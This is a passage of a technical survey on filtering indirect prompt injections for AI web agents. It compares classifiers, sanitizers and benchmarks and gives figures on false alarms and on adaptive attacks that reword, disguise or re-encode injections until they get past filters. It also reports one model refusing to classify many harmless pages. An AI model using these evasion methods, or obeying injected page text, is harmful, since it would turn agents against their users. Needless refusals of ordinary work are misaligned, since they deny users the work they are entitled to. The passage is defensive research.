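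Better rules could catch the attacks inside code, for example by testing code for misplaced characters too. The visible instructions are ordinary letters in an ordinary paragraph, so no rule about characters or styling can distinguish a sentence written to tell the agent that the bin subscription is free from one written to tell residents that it costs £52.

Attackers can also reword visible instructions freely, so a filter has to judge what the words mean to catch them. Guo and Wei repeated their test on 2,350 real pages from blogs, documentation and forums, first with the original instructions and then with a set revised to get past defences. The revised set raised the attacks' success rate from 12.0% to 15.8% with HTML clean-up, and from 19.1% to 22.2% with character clean-up.

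## How well do classifiers tell injected pages from ordinary ones?

A classifier is needed to catch instructions written in ordinary visible words. In a 2026 test on 18,350 web pages, a small classifier caught about 98% of the injected pages and wrongly flagged 1.35% of the harmless ones. But injected pages are so rare on the web that nearly all of this classifier's alarms in ordinary browsing would probably be false.

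### From a page to a score

Developers usually build a small classifier from an existing language model. They replace the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, called a logit, and train the model on pages labelled as injected or harmless. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−f)) turns a logit f into the probability that a page contains an injection. A logit of 0 means 50%, 2 means 88% and −2 means 12%.

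The filter scores each page and flags it if the score is above a threshold that the developer chooses. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. Chen and colleagues built the BrowseSafe++ benchmark from pages that a browser agent had read, and measured this trade-off for their own classifier, BrowseSafe-Guard. On the Markdown view of their test pages, it found about 94% of the injections and wrongly flagged 7.40% of the harmless pages. With a higher threshold, it wrongly flagged only 0.88% of the harmless pages but found about 84% of the injections.

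A developer can also use a general-purpose language model as a classifier by asking it whether a page contains an injection. But its output is usually just yes or no, so the developer has no threshold to adjust.

A page is often much longer than the text a small classifier reads at once. BrowseSafe-Guard therefore reads the page in overlapping windows of 512 tokens and uses the highest logit from any window as the page's score, so one suspicious passage anywhere is enough to flag the page. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier classifier that also flags the whole page if any part of it looks like an attack. But that classifier cuts long pages into pieces that do not overlap, so an injection that falls across a cut may look harmless in both pieces.

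Every extra piece is another chance of a false alarm. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WAInjectBench*, give an example in which a combination of detectors wrongly flagged 2.48% of harmless comments and issue reports. Their pages contained 6.717 of these segments on average. If errors in different segments are independent, the share of harmless pages with at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.717 = 0.155

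or 15.5%. Long pages demand far more accuracy. The 25,000-token documentation page in Anthropic's example would fill at least 49 windows of 512 tokens, so an error rate of just 0.1% per window would flag nearly 5% of such pages by mistake.

### Why harmless pages cause false alarms

Ordinary web pages often contain instructions. Shops tell visitors to enter a code at checkout, help pages tell them to ignore a warning, and shared documents tell colleagues whom to email. An instruction meant to divert an agent may use the same words.

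Li and Liu (2024) showed in *InjecGuard* that early classifiers relied too heavily on single words. They picked out 113 words that were much more common in attacks than in ordinary requests, and had a language model write 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of them. None of the four open-source classifiers they tested got more than 60% of these sentences right, where guessing would get 50%. One classifier flagged a question about whether a programmer could ignore a warning in some code, because it gave the word "ignore" far more weight than the rest of the sentence.

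Li and Liu then tested their own classifier for the same bias by running it on each token in its vocabulary separately. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token it flagged was one it had wrongly learned to associate with attacks. They generated 1,000 harmless sentences from the flagged tokens and added them to the training data. The finished classifier's average accuracy was above 83% across attacks, ordinary text and sentences with trigger words.

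This did not make the classifier safe to put in front of an agent. Now called PIGuard, it is the detector that sharply lowered benign utility in *AutoDojo*.

Web pages also contain harmless elements, such as comments and hidden form fields, that resemble places to hide instructions. Zhang and colleagues added varying numbers of these to their test pages and measured the average accuracy of more than 20 models, giving equal weight to injected and harmless pages. Accuracy was about 90% on pages with none and about 81% on pages with three. Adding more than three made little further difference. The size of the initial drop is uncertain because only 44 pages had none.

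Classifiers raise more false alarms on text unlike their training data. In *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) planted instructions in documents from two question-answering collections and trained three small models on each collection. The false-positive rate never exceeded 0.22% on harmless documents from the collection used in training, but ranged from 0.44% to 27.33% on those from the other collection. Reducing the share of attacks in the training data usually lowered the false-positive rate but lowered recall by more.

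A developer who measures false alarms only on pages like the training data may therefore get a figure that is much too low. *WARD*, which proposes another classifier for web agents, still lists high false-alarm rates among the weaknesses of existing classifiers.

### Training on matched pairs

If most of the injected pages in a training set are forum posts and most of the harmless ones are news stories, a classifier can score well just by recognising forums. Chen and colleagues designed the training of BrowseSafe-Guard to reduce this problem. Each injected page in BrowseSafe++ has a control, a copy of the same page without the injection. Both versions contain the same buttons, help text and other legitimate instructions.

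The text version of BrowseSafe-Guard started as Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). During training it receives the passage around an injection and the matching passage from the control. For each pair, the training process adjusts the parameters to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

L = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ Softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

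Here x⁺ is the injected passage, x⁻ is its control, and f gives the logit of each.

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) penalizes wrong or uncertain classifications. For the injected passage it equals ln(1 + e^(−f(x⁺))), which is close to zero when the logit is high and grows as the logit falls. For the control it equals ln(1 + e^(f(x⁻))), which is close to zero when the logit is low. The factor ½ averages the two penalties. This part of the loss trains the classifier to classify a page without comparing it to a control, since it will have no control in use.

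The remaining term compares the two passages. Softplus(z) is ln(1 + e^z), which is close to zero when z is well below zero and close to z when z is large. The penalty is therefore small only if the injected passage scores well above its control. The margin m, which is 0.5, is the lead the injected passage should have. The weight λ, which is 0.75, sets how much the comparison counts.

If a pair comes from a help page full of commands, and these commands raise both logits by the same amount, the comparison term stays the same because it depends only on the difference between the logits. The classifier can reduce this term only by responding to the injection.

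Two made-up pairs show the effect:

| Logit of injected passage | Logit of control | Average BCE | 0.75 × Softplus | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 1.43 |

With a threshold of 0, the classifier would get the first pair right but flag both passages in the second. The loss for the second pair is about five times as high, so that pair changes the parameters more.

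### The BrowseSafe++ detection test

Chen and colleagues trained BrowseSafe-Guard on 29,500 pairs and tested it on the other 9,175, in HTML, Markdown and accessibility-tree form. They also had 16 other models classify the same pages. In the prompt for these models, they described the signs of an attack and told the models to prefer the answer "safe" unless malicious intent was clear.

The table shows BrowseSafe-Guard and seven of the other models. F1, which combines precision and recall, runs from 0 to 100 here. The recall figures are estimates based on the published accuracy and false-positive rates and the fact that half of the test pages contain an injection.

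| Model | F1 on HTML | Recall on HTML | False positives, HTML | False positives, Markdown | False positives, accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29 | 98% | 1.35% | 7.40% | 5.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 | 97% | 14.32% | 15.10% | 13.82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.32 | 98% | 20.99% | 21.21% | 19.13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.85 | 98% | 22.71% | 19.18% | 17.50% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.22 | 99% | 25.32% | 20.98% | 27.64% |
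| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50 | 80% | 4.03% | 3.77% | 4.84% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.90 | 98% | 66.92% | 68.66% | 71.10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.76 | 11% | 1.41% | 6.45% | 4.73% |

Most of the large models found nearly all the injections, though a model that recognised an injection in this test sometimes still followed it during a task. As filters, they raised too many false alarms. GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 of the prompted models in all three views but still flagged about one harmless page in seven. Opus 5.5 raised far fewer false alarms but missed about a fifth of the injections in HTML.

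Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify 42% of the injected HTML pages and 18% of the harmless ones. If a filter treated each refusal as an alarm, it would wrongly flag 23.57% of the harmless pages.

BrowseSafe-Guard did worse on Markdown than on HTML, and the separate thresholds for the two formats don't fully explain the gap. With the stricter thresholds, false-positive rates were similar (0.83% on HTML and 0.88% on Markdown), but recall was about 97% on HTML and 84% on Markdown. The HTML result is therefore not a reliable guide for developers whose agents read Markdown.

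Checking more than one view of a page can find attacks that a single view misses. The model GPT-OSS 20B found 73.70% of the injections in its best view and 87.68% in at least one of the three views. A filter that flagged a page if the model detected an injection in any view would also raise the false alarms from all three.

A second version of BrowseSafe-Guard, which reads screenshots, reached an F1 of 93.32 with 6.08% false positives. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the best of the four other models tested on screenshots, reached an F1 of 78.70 with 28.08% false positives.

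### Why the benchmark may flatter the classifier

The researchers trained and tested BrowseSafe-Guard on pages from the same collection, which they also used to set its thresholds. The other models had neither advantage. The comparison therefore shows what training on suitable examples can achieve, but not how well BrowseSafe-Guard would do on pages from another source.

To protect people's privacy, the researchers had a language model write new prose for each page, but they kept the injection's original wording. The injection may therefore be the only passage on an injected page in its original style, and the control page has no such passage. A classifier trained on these pairs could learn to detect the change of style as well as the attack. A test on unaltered pages would show whether this matters.

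The way the attacks were selected probably raises every model's recall. The test leaves out any attack that both the agent's own classifier and the text patterns missed, or that the vote by language models did not confirm. GPT-5.5 cast two of the six votes, so its recall of 98% partly reflects agreement with its own votes.

Attacks also change over time. The 2026 pages contained 133 combinations of technique, placement and aim that had not appeared in the 2025 pages. Role manipulation grew from 21.4% of distinct injections in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026. Chen and colleagues recorded a date for every injection, so a future study could train a classifier on older attacks and test it on newer ones.

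### How classifiers do on unfamiliar attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested their classifier, a fine-tuned model with 30 billion parameters, on an older benchmark of 14,719 pages in which the injections were synthetic. It reached an F1 of 90.4 and a recall of 84.1%. They had chosen its threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%, but the rate calculated from the published test scores is about 1.7%.

They then retrained the classifier several times, each time leaving out one kind of variation that appeared in the test. F1 was 93.5 on unfamiliar websites, 86.3 on unfamiliar types of attack, and 78.8 on injections in unfamiliar parts of a page. Chen, Li and colleagues also found that their models did well when an injection was in the same part of a document as in training, but much worse when it was elsewhere, especially if all the training injections had been at the start or the end.

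The models that Zhang and colleagues tested had an average accuracy of over 90% for injections in comments, hidden form fields and data attributes, but only about 75% for those in ordinary paragraphs. HTML clean-up can remove many of the hidden injections, so a classifier that runs after it mainly has to deal with the ones that are harder to detect.

*WAInjectBench* gives much lower estimates of recall. Liu and colleagues collected 991 malicious texts from published attacks on web agents, along with 2,707 harmless ones. They tested five text detectors, none of which had been trained on attacks against web agents. The best was a prompt that asked GPT-4o whether the text contained a malicious instruction. It found 27.65% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 0.11% of the harmless texts. Combining the five detectors, so that a text was flagged if any of them flagged it, raised recall to only 30.78%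 and false positives to 1.70%.

One of the five methods, known-answer detection, asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text being checked. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has presumably followed an instruction in the text. This method caught none of the 991 attacks.

The low recall has two main causes. First, 390 of the malicious texts contained no explicit instruction, and the combined detectors found only 17 of these. One such attack adds a form field to a page so that the agent will type the user's personal details into it. Second, the detectors missed nearly all the texts from pop-up windows, where other text obscures the instruction. They caught about 288 of the 601 texts with explicit instructions, but only 3 of the 216 that came from pop-ups. Without the pop-ups, their recall on explicit instructions would be about 74%.

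GPT-4o identified 75% of the pop-up attacks from screenshots, but less than 1% from their text.

A simple classifier trained on malicious forum posts and issue reports from one benchmark detected 90% of the other attacks from that benchmark, but none of the attacks from other sources.

Part of the gap between this benchmark and BrowseSafe++ comes from the age of the detectors, since GPT-4o is much older than GPT-6 Astra. But the attacks also differ. In BrowseSafe++, 96% of the injections use an explicit style, so high recall there is weak evidence that a classifier can find attacks that contain no clear command.

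### Speed and cost

BrowseSafe-Guard takes 213 milliseconds on one graphics processor to process the average HTML page, 144 for an accessibility tree and 81 for Markdown. These times are longer than the total of about 36 milliseconds that Guo and Wei measured for clean-up steps, but short compared with the time a large model takes to answer.

The classifier costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages on a rented processor. The leading prompted models cost between $18.95 and $180.61, roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much.

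Large models can also be slow. In the 2025 test by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 23 to 36 seconds per page and GPT-5 took about two seconds, while their own classifier took less than one. Checking 50 pages one after another would take about 100 seconds with GPT-5, compared with about 11 seconds for BrowseSafe-Guard on HTML.

Zhang and colleagues reduce the delay by running the classifier while the agent's model plans its next step. The software then has to hold back that step until the result arrives. This gives up one advantage of a strict boundary filter, which checks the page before the model receives it.

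A classifier can also be too small to catch most injections. PromptGuard 2, a family of open classifiers from Meta, takes 0.19 seconds per page without a graphics card, but in the same test its larger version, with 86 million parameters, found only 22% of the injections.

### How many alarms would be real

In the BrowseSafe++ test, half the pages contained an injection, so about 99% of BrowseSafe-Guard's alarms on HTML were correct. Injected pages are much rarer in real browsing, where Khodayari and colleagues found only about 8 per million.

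If a fraction p of all pages contain an injection, r is the filter's recall and q is its false-positive rate, then

precision = rp / (rp + q(1 − p))

With a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 1.35%, BrowseSafe-Guard would catch nearly all of the 8 injected pages in a million. It would also flag about 13,500 harmless pages, so only about one flagged page in 1,700 would contain an injection.

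The stricter threshold does not change this much, since a false-positive rate of 0.83% still means 8,300 false alarms per million harmless pages. The filter would have to flag only about 8 per million for half of its alarms to be real.

Each part of this calculation is uncertain. The figure of 8 per million is a lower bound for the open web, and an agent may encounter attacks more often than that.

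For BrowseSafe++, the language models confirmed injections on 58,036 different pages that one agent had read over nearly 13 months, or about 150 a day. The total number of pages it read is not public, but the rate would be about 150 per million if it read a million different pages a day, and about 15 per million if it read ten million. The true rate could be higher, because the collection included only a sample of the pages that matched text patterns.

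The measured false-positive rate may be higher than the rate in ordinary browsing. The harmless pages in BrowseSafe++ are copies of pages that carried an injection, and many of the originals had already triggered the agent's classifier. The copies may therefore contain more commands and more discussion of AI than most pages. To illustrate the effect of a lower rate, the last column of the next table assumes one-tenth of the measured rate. However, the results from Chen, Li and colleagues show that unfamiliar pages can also raise the rate.

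| Injected pages per million | Caught | Wrongly flagged at 1.35% | Precision at 1.35% | Precision at 0.135% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 13,500 | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| 80 | 78 | 13,499 | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 980 | 13,487 | 6.8% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 9,795 | 13,365 | 42% | 88% |
| 500,000 | 489,750 | 6,750 | 98.6% | 99.9% |

At the measured false-positive rate, about one page in 74 would have to contain an injection for half the alarms to be real. That proportion is far above any estimate for the open web, but an inbox under attack could reach it.

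In actual use, the agent's own classifier flagged roughly 603,000 pages. Even if these included every injection confirmed by the language models' votes, no more than about 11% of the alarms would have been real. That share is much higher than 0.06%, which suggests that the agent encountered more attacks than the public web average, that its classifier had a lower false-positive rate than BrowseSafe-Guard, or both.

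A list of phrases can be more precise than a classifier. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion Common Crawl pages for a list of phrases and found 20,350 matching pages, of which 9,676 contained real injections, a precision of 48%. The search therefore wrongly flagged about 9 pages per million, compared with 13,500 for BrowseSafe-Guard. It was also cheap enough to run on all the pages, whereas the researchers ruled out classifiers because of the computing cost. At current prices, running BrowseSafe-Guard on that many pages would cost about $216,000.

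The weakness of a phrase list is recall, which this search could not measure. In BrowseSafe++, only 11% of the injections rely mainly on a command to ignore earlier instructions. A list can include other kinds of phrases, but attackers can reword those too.

A developer could also have a larger model recheck the pages that a small classifier flags. Zhang and colleagues recommend this for borderline cases. For every million pages, about 13,500 would be rechecked, which would cost between $256 and $2,440 at the prices above. If Opus 5.5 did the rechecking and its errors were independent of the classifier's, about 540 false alarms and 6 of the 8 real attacks would still be flagged. In practice the errors probably overlap, because a page that is hard for one model to classify is more likely to be hard for another.

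Low precision matters most when a person has to review every alarm. If the filter blocks pages automatically, how often it interrupts a task matters more to the user. Suppose an agent reads 20 harmless pages in Markdown and false alarms are independent. The filter has a 79% chance of blocking at least one of them at a false-positive rate of 7.40%, and a 16% chance at 0.88%.

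## How far does filtering cut successful attacks, and what does it cost in finished tasks?

Researchers run a whole agent with and without a filter to measure how many successful attacks the filter prevents and how many tasks it spoils, because detection scores alone do not show either. In these tests, filters stopped most attacks with fixed wording, but attackers who could revise their text still sometimes got past them. Several filters also prevented the agent from finishing a large share of its ordinary tasks.

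### How AgentDojo tests an agent

Most of these tests use AgentDojo, the set of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking applications. In one of its tasks, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, so the agent reads the file with one tool and sends the money with another. In the attacked version, the file also contains an instruction to send a small payment to a different account. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a version of AgentDojo with 949 attack cases.

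An agent can pay the user's bill and still follow an injected instruction to pay the attacker, so researchers also report utility under attack, the share of user tasks that the agent completes while an injection is present.

AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the agent carries it out with the right details, so an agent that tries to pay the attacker but enters the wrong account number counts as safe. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests a defence that turns text into images, therefore adds a looser count that includes failed attempts.

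### A filter that rewrites each result

The filter that Bhagwatkar and colleagues call a sanitizer is a second language model that removes injections from each tool result and outputs the rest in the original format. The agent receives only this cleaned version.

They compared the sanitizer with a small detector from the company Protect AI, which classifies each result as a whole. They also tested a "minimizer", which removes unnecessary private data from the agent's outgoing tool calls. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

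| Defence | Attack success rate | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.69% | 83.02% | 50.01% |
| Detector | 7.95% | 41.49% | 21.14% |
| Minimizer | 18.15% | 70.01% | 50.03% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 74.09% | 69.15% |
| Sanitizer and minimizer | 0% | 58.41% | 58.59% |

The detector prevented most of the attacks but halved how many ordinary tasks the agent completed. The sanitizer stopped every attack and lowered benign utility, the share of tasks completed when there is no attack, by about 9 points. The actual drop may be closer to 15 points, because another table in the paper gives the sanitizer's benign utility as 67.68%. On a corrected version of the benchmark, benign utility fell from 81.97% to 67.10%.

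The sanitizer's effect on benign utility varied widely between applications. It lowered benign utility from 92.06% to 60.32% in the messaging tasks, some of which involve reading web pages, but only from 75% to 70% in the travel tasks.

The researchers found nine tasks that failed more often with the sanitizer in at least two of three runs. In two of them, the sanitizer had removed something the agent needed. They attributed the other seven to the agent, because the cleaned results still contained the necessary information. They also reported that the sanitizer missed 0.47% of attacks and never raised a false alarm, but the second claim is hard to reconcile with the two tasks in which it removed needed content.

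The minimizer made stranger mistakes. In one travel task, the agent called a tool to get the prices of four hotels. The minimizer replaced their names with those of famous hotels, including the Ritz Paris and the Savoy, so the agent could not get the requested prices.

The detector and the sanitizer differed more on tau-bench, a benchmark of long conversations in which an agent uses tools to help a user. Without a defence, 56.09% of attacks succeeded, and the agent finished 51.73% of tasks when there was no attack. Both filters stopped every attack, but the share of attack-free tasks finished fell to 6.90% with the detector and rose to 59.09% with the sanitizer. The rise is odd, since these runs contained no injections to remove.

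*CT0* (2026) reports similar variation among three other filters on 32 AgentDojo tasks. Without a filter, 16 of 64 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 23 of the 32 ordinary tasks. One filter reduced successful attacks to 4 but also reduced completed tasks to 13. With another, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks. No attack succeeded against the third filter, a fixed set of text patterns, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 without a filter.

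### Why blocking a result costs more than removing a passage

Suppose a filter wrongly flags the sentence "Please pay by bank transfer" in a harmless bill as an injection. If the filter removes only that sentence, the agent can probably still pay the bill, because the amount and account number remain. If it blocks the whole file, the agent receives none of the payment details.

Even when the detector correctly flags an injection, the task can fail because the bill is in the same file. This helps explain why utility under attack was 69.15% with the sanitizer but only 21.14% with the detector.

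False alarms also do more damage in tasks that need more results, since each result can trigger one. If a filter wrongly blocked 18% of harmless results and its errors were independent, a task that needs ten results would receive all of them only about 14% of the time. On tau-bench, benign utility with the detector was 13% of what it was without one, so even a moderate error rate could cause a drop that large in long tasks.

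Some detectors have much higher error rates on AgentDojo. *AgentSentry* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 61% to 65% on harmless runs for a detector built on DeBERTa, the small language model that Protect AI's detector also uses. PIGuard's loss of benign utility on this benchmark is therefore not an isolated case.

### Time and tokens

The agent finishes more tasks with the sanitizer than with the detector, but the sanitizer is slow. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' agent took about 8.5 minutes to go through AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without a defence and about 28 minutes with the sanitizer, 3.3 times as long. With attacks present, it took 3.5 times as long.

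Median output tokens per task rose from 271 to 723 because the sanitizer writes out every result again. The researchers also report that median input tokens fell from 2,004 to 1,030, which is surprising because the sanitizer has to read each result before the agent does.

These costs would be higher for long web pages. The sanitizer would have to write out nearly 25,000 tokens to clean the 25,000-token documentation page in Anthropic's example. By comparison, BrowseSafe-Guard takes about a fifth of a second for an average HTML page.

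Sanitizing only the results that seem to be steering the agent can save time. *CausalArmor* (2026) estimates how strongly outside text influences the agent's next action, and sanitizes that text only if its influence outweighs that of the user's request. Attack success was near zero, and ordinary tasks took hardly longer than without a defence. But the agent's model has to read the text before its influence can be measured, so this is not a strict boundary filter.

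### Flaws in the benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that the attacks in current benchmarks are too weak, so they do not conclude from their results that the problem is solved. AgentDojo's standard injection has conspicuous tags around it and follows the same pattern each time, so a language model can easily recognise it.

They also found errors in how the benchmarks measure success. In some AgentDojo tasks, the injection replaces information that the user's task requires. One attacked bill lists no amounts, so the agent cannot pay it even if it ignores the injection. In another task, the agent has to send Alice a summary, and the code checks that her inbox contains exactly one new message. If the attack makes the agent send her a second message, the user's task counts as failed even though Alice received the summary.

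Correcting such errors raised an undefended agent's utility under attack from 60.87% to 72.19%, so the benchmark's errors had caused some of the damage previously attributed to attacks. Another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, added the attacker's tool to the agent's plan even when the agent had not chosen it. When the researchers stopped this, the attack success rate fell from about 70% to 9.25%.

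### Attacks that change in response

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises after seeing how the agent or its filter behaved. Google had already tested defences against such attacks in May 2025. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the user's conversation with Gemini 2.0 contains a passport number. The user asks for a summary of a calendar event, and a hidden instruction tells the agent to copy the number into an event that the attacker can read.

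Eight defences were tested against three automated attack methods. Each method developed attacks first on an undefended model and then with the defence in place. The second set of attacks did at least as well as the first in 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and method. In the other eight it did worse, perhaps because the defence made it harder for the search to tell which changes helped, although attacks that could beat the defence still existed.

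One of these defences was a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. It can catch strings of nearly random characters, but an injection in fluent English has a perplexity similar to that of normal text. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, even without being adapted to the filter.

Fixed tests also exaggerated the benefit of training. After Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist injections, the success rate of a set of old attacks fell from 92% to 18%. But a new search against the trained model found an attack that succeeded in 94.6% of the calendar tests. Adding a warning after the retrieved text, telling the model not to reveal private information, lowered this to 6.2%, though such a warning could also stop users from sharing their own information when they want to.

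*Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (Hackett et al., 2025) describes attacks that got past several well-known detectors, including ones from Microsoft and Meta. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), attackers with large resources and full knowledge of the defence achieved success rates above 90% against many published defences.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested their sanitizer in three stages, using only AgentDojo's messaging tasks. They first tried a standard attack. If it failed, they disguised the injection as harmless information from a trusted source. If that failed too, a language model rewrote the injection up to ten times.

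They ran the same test on PromptArmor, a research defence that shares its name with the security company. PromptArmor uses a language model to identify suspicious passages and ordinary software to delete them. Its developers had reported an attack success rate of 0.47% on AgentDojo.

| Defence | Stage 1 | Added in stage 2 | Added in stage 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
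| Sanitizer | 0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

Bhagwatkar and colleagues think the sanitizer did better because it writes a new version of the result instead of searching for suspicious phrases to delete. But rewriting can also help the attacker. In one test, the researchers wrote the injection in an unusual set of characters. The sanitizer detected the danger, but it translated the message into plain English instead of removing it, and the agent made the hotel booking the attacker wanted.

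The attacker in the third stage also had more help than most real attackers would, because the model that rewrote the injections had information about how the defence worked and received feedback from it.

*AutoDojo* assumes a weaker attacker, who does not know which defence the agent uses and sees only how often an injection succeeds. This is realistic for some crimes, since thieves can count the payments that reach their account. In each of six rounds, a language model examines the best attempts so far and writes a new one. The injection has to work for several user requests, because whoever writes a web page usually doesn't know what its visitors will ask.

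Against an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the attack success rates were:

| Filter | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI's detector | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter, which rewrites results | 12.6% | 33.4% |

Without a filter, the adaptive attack succeeded in 52.4% of cases, so the filters stopped about a third to 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. This was far fewer than the fixed test suggested. Across the models tested, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector also lowered benign utility by a quarter to a half. With an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more resistant model, the adaptive attack got past PIGuard in only 4.6% of cases.

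The attack's success also depended on how much the user's request left for the page to decide. Some requests, such as changing an address to one the user gives, specify everything the agent needs to do. Others, such as doing everything on a to-do list at a web address, let the page determine the actions. The adaptive attack succeeded against PIGuard in 17.3% of the fully specified tasks and 54.2% of the open ones. In an open task, the injection can look like another item on the list, and a filter that searches for instructions cannot easily distinguish it from the real items, which are also instructions.

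### What 64 attempts can do

Chen and colleagues studied adaptive attacks on browser agents, starting from injections in their BrowseSafe++ benchmark. Their system, BrowseSafe-Adapt, gives an agent a user task and a web page containing the injection, in a closed environment with mock files, messages and private data. The first attempt uses the original injection. If it fails, one language model analyses why, another revises the injection, and the environment resets before the next attempt.

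The system can change the injection's wording, format and position, but not the user's request or the rest of the page. The attack's goal is also fixed, so the system cannot switch to an easier one. It stops when the attack succeeds or after 64 attempts. The next table gives the share of 1,024 tasks in which the attack succeeded.

| Agent's model | Original injection | Up to 64 attempts, goals that affect only the answer | Up to 64 attempts, goals that change files, messages or settings | Up to 64 attempts, all goals |
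|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 40.57% | 7.90% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 81.43% | 28.52% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 86.00% | 59.45% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 96.86% | 83.51% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 98.00% | 82.13% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 96.86% | 90.03% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 97.00% | 91.41% | 95.41% |

Testing an agent on the original injections shows little about how it copes with a persistent attacker. The original injections almost never worked on Kimi K2, for example, but the revised ones nearly always did.

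The overall rates combine attacks that differ in seriousness. The published rates suggest that in about two-thirds of the tasks, the attacker only wanted to change the agent's answer. This can do harm, for instance if the answer recommends a fraudulent shop, but it is usually less serious than sending a private file. For goals that required an action, the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 5 was 7.90%, less than a tenth of the rate against Kimi K2.

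### The same attacks with a filter in place

Chen and colleagues then repeated the test with BrowseSafe-Guard in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, using the same tasks and search procedure. The classifier checked the Markdown version of each page before the agent received it. If it flagged the page, the agent was told the page had been blocked and continued without it. This is the most direct test described here of what a fast boundary filter adds to a browser agent.

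| Measure | No filter | BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the original injection | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Success within 64 attempts, for goals that require an action | 82.13% | 66.67% |
| Average number of attempts | 9.73 | 16.98 |
| Tasks completed when nobody attacks | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The filter raised the attacker's average number of attempts by about 75%, counting each failed search as 64 attempts. It helped most against attackers who gave up early, preventing about a quarter of the successes within 8 attempts but only a tenth of those within 64.

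The filter blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections, but successful original attacks fell only from 41 to 14. If it had blocked effective and ineffective injections equally often, only about two of the 41 would have succeeded. The effective injections may have been harder to detect. Attacks can also succeed on a blocked page. After 64 attempts, 14 of the 862 successful attacks had done so, in some cases because the goal was to disrupt the user's task.

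The agent also completed the user's task in 182 of the 194 successful attacks that required an action, so most of these users would have seen no obvious sign that anything was wrong.

BrowseSafe-Guard wrongly blocked 6.93% of the harmless pages, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell by 6.64 percentage points. Nearly every false alarm therefore made a task fail, which is the disadvantage of blocking whole pages when a task depends on a single page.

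A rough calculation suggests that the filter stops far more ordinary tasks than attacks. Suppose an agent carries out a million tasks and one in a thousand involves an injected page. If the injections are like the original ones in the benchmark, the filter prevents about 26 successful attacks and stops the agent from completing about 66,000 ordinary tasks, or roughly 2,500 for each attack prevented. If every attacker can make eight attempts, the filter prevents about 186 attacks, and the agent loses roughly 360 ordinary tasks for each one.

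This ratio does not determine whether the filter is worthwhile, because a successful attack may expose private files, while a lost task is often just an annoyance. The ratio also depends on the filter's threshold. The stricter setting that Chen and colleagues tested wrongly flags 0.88% of harmless Markdown pages, which would reduce the loss to about 9,000 tasks, but the filter would miss more injections.

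### Copied attacks and persistent attackers

Filters are well suited to the most common injections on the web today. In the archive study, a few dozen templates covered nearly all the injections, and a developer can add a copied attack to a filter's training data once and catch it wherever it appears. Many pages had carried an injection for at least a year, and people who leave the same text in place for that long are probably not testing it against filters.

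However, these copied attacks rarely succeed against current agents even without a filter, so a filter can prevent less harm. BrowseSafe-Guard may also block them well partly because it was trained on other pages from the same collection.

Limiting persistent attackers to a few attempts would make a filter more useful, as the difference between 8 and 64 attempts shows. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page often cannot see what a visiting agent did, and each failed attempt gives someone a chance to report the page.

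Attackers can test an injection on their own account with the same agent, using a task like those they expect from users, and publish it only after it works. BrowseSafe-Adapt tailors each injection to one task, so its results are most relevant to an attacker who can predict what a particular user will ask. *AutoDojo*'s injections have to work for several requests, so its lower success rates are a better guide to attacks on a page's general visitors.

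A company that runs both the agent and the filter might notice an attacker testing injections, because one account would trigger dozens of alarms on slightly different versions of the same page. But if the filter is free to download, as PIGuard is, the attacker can test injections privately, and the company won't see any of the attempts before the actual attack.

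## What does a filter add to a resistant model and an agent with limited powers?

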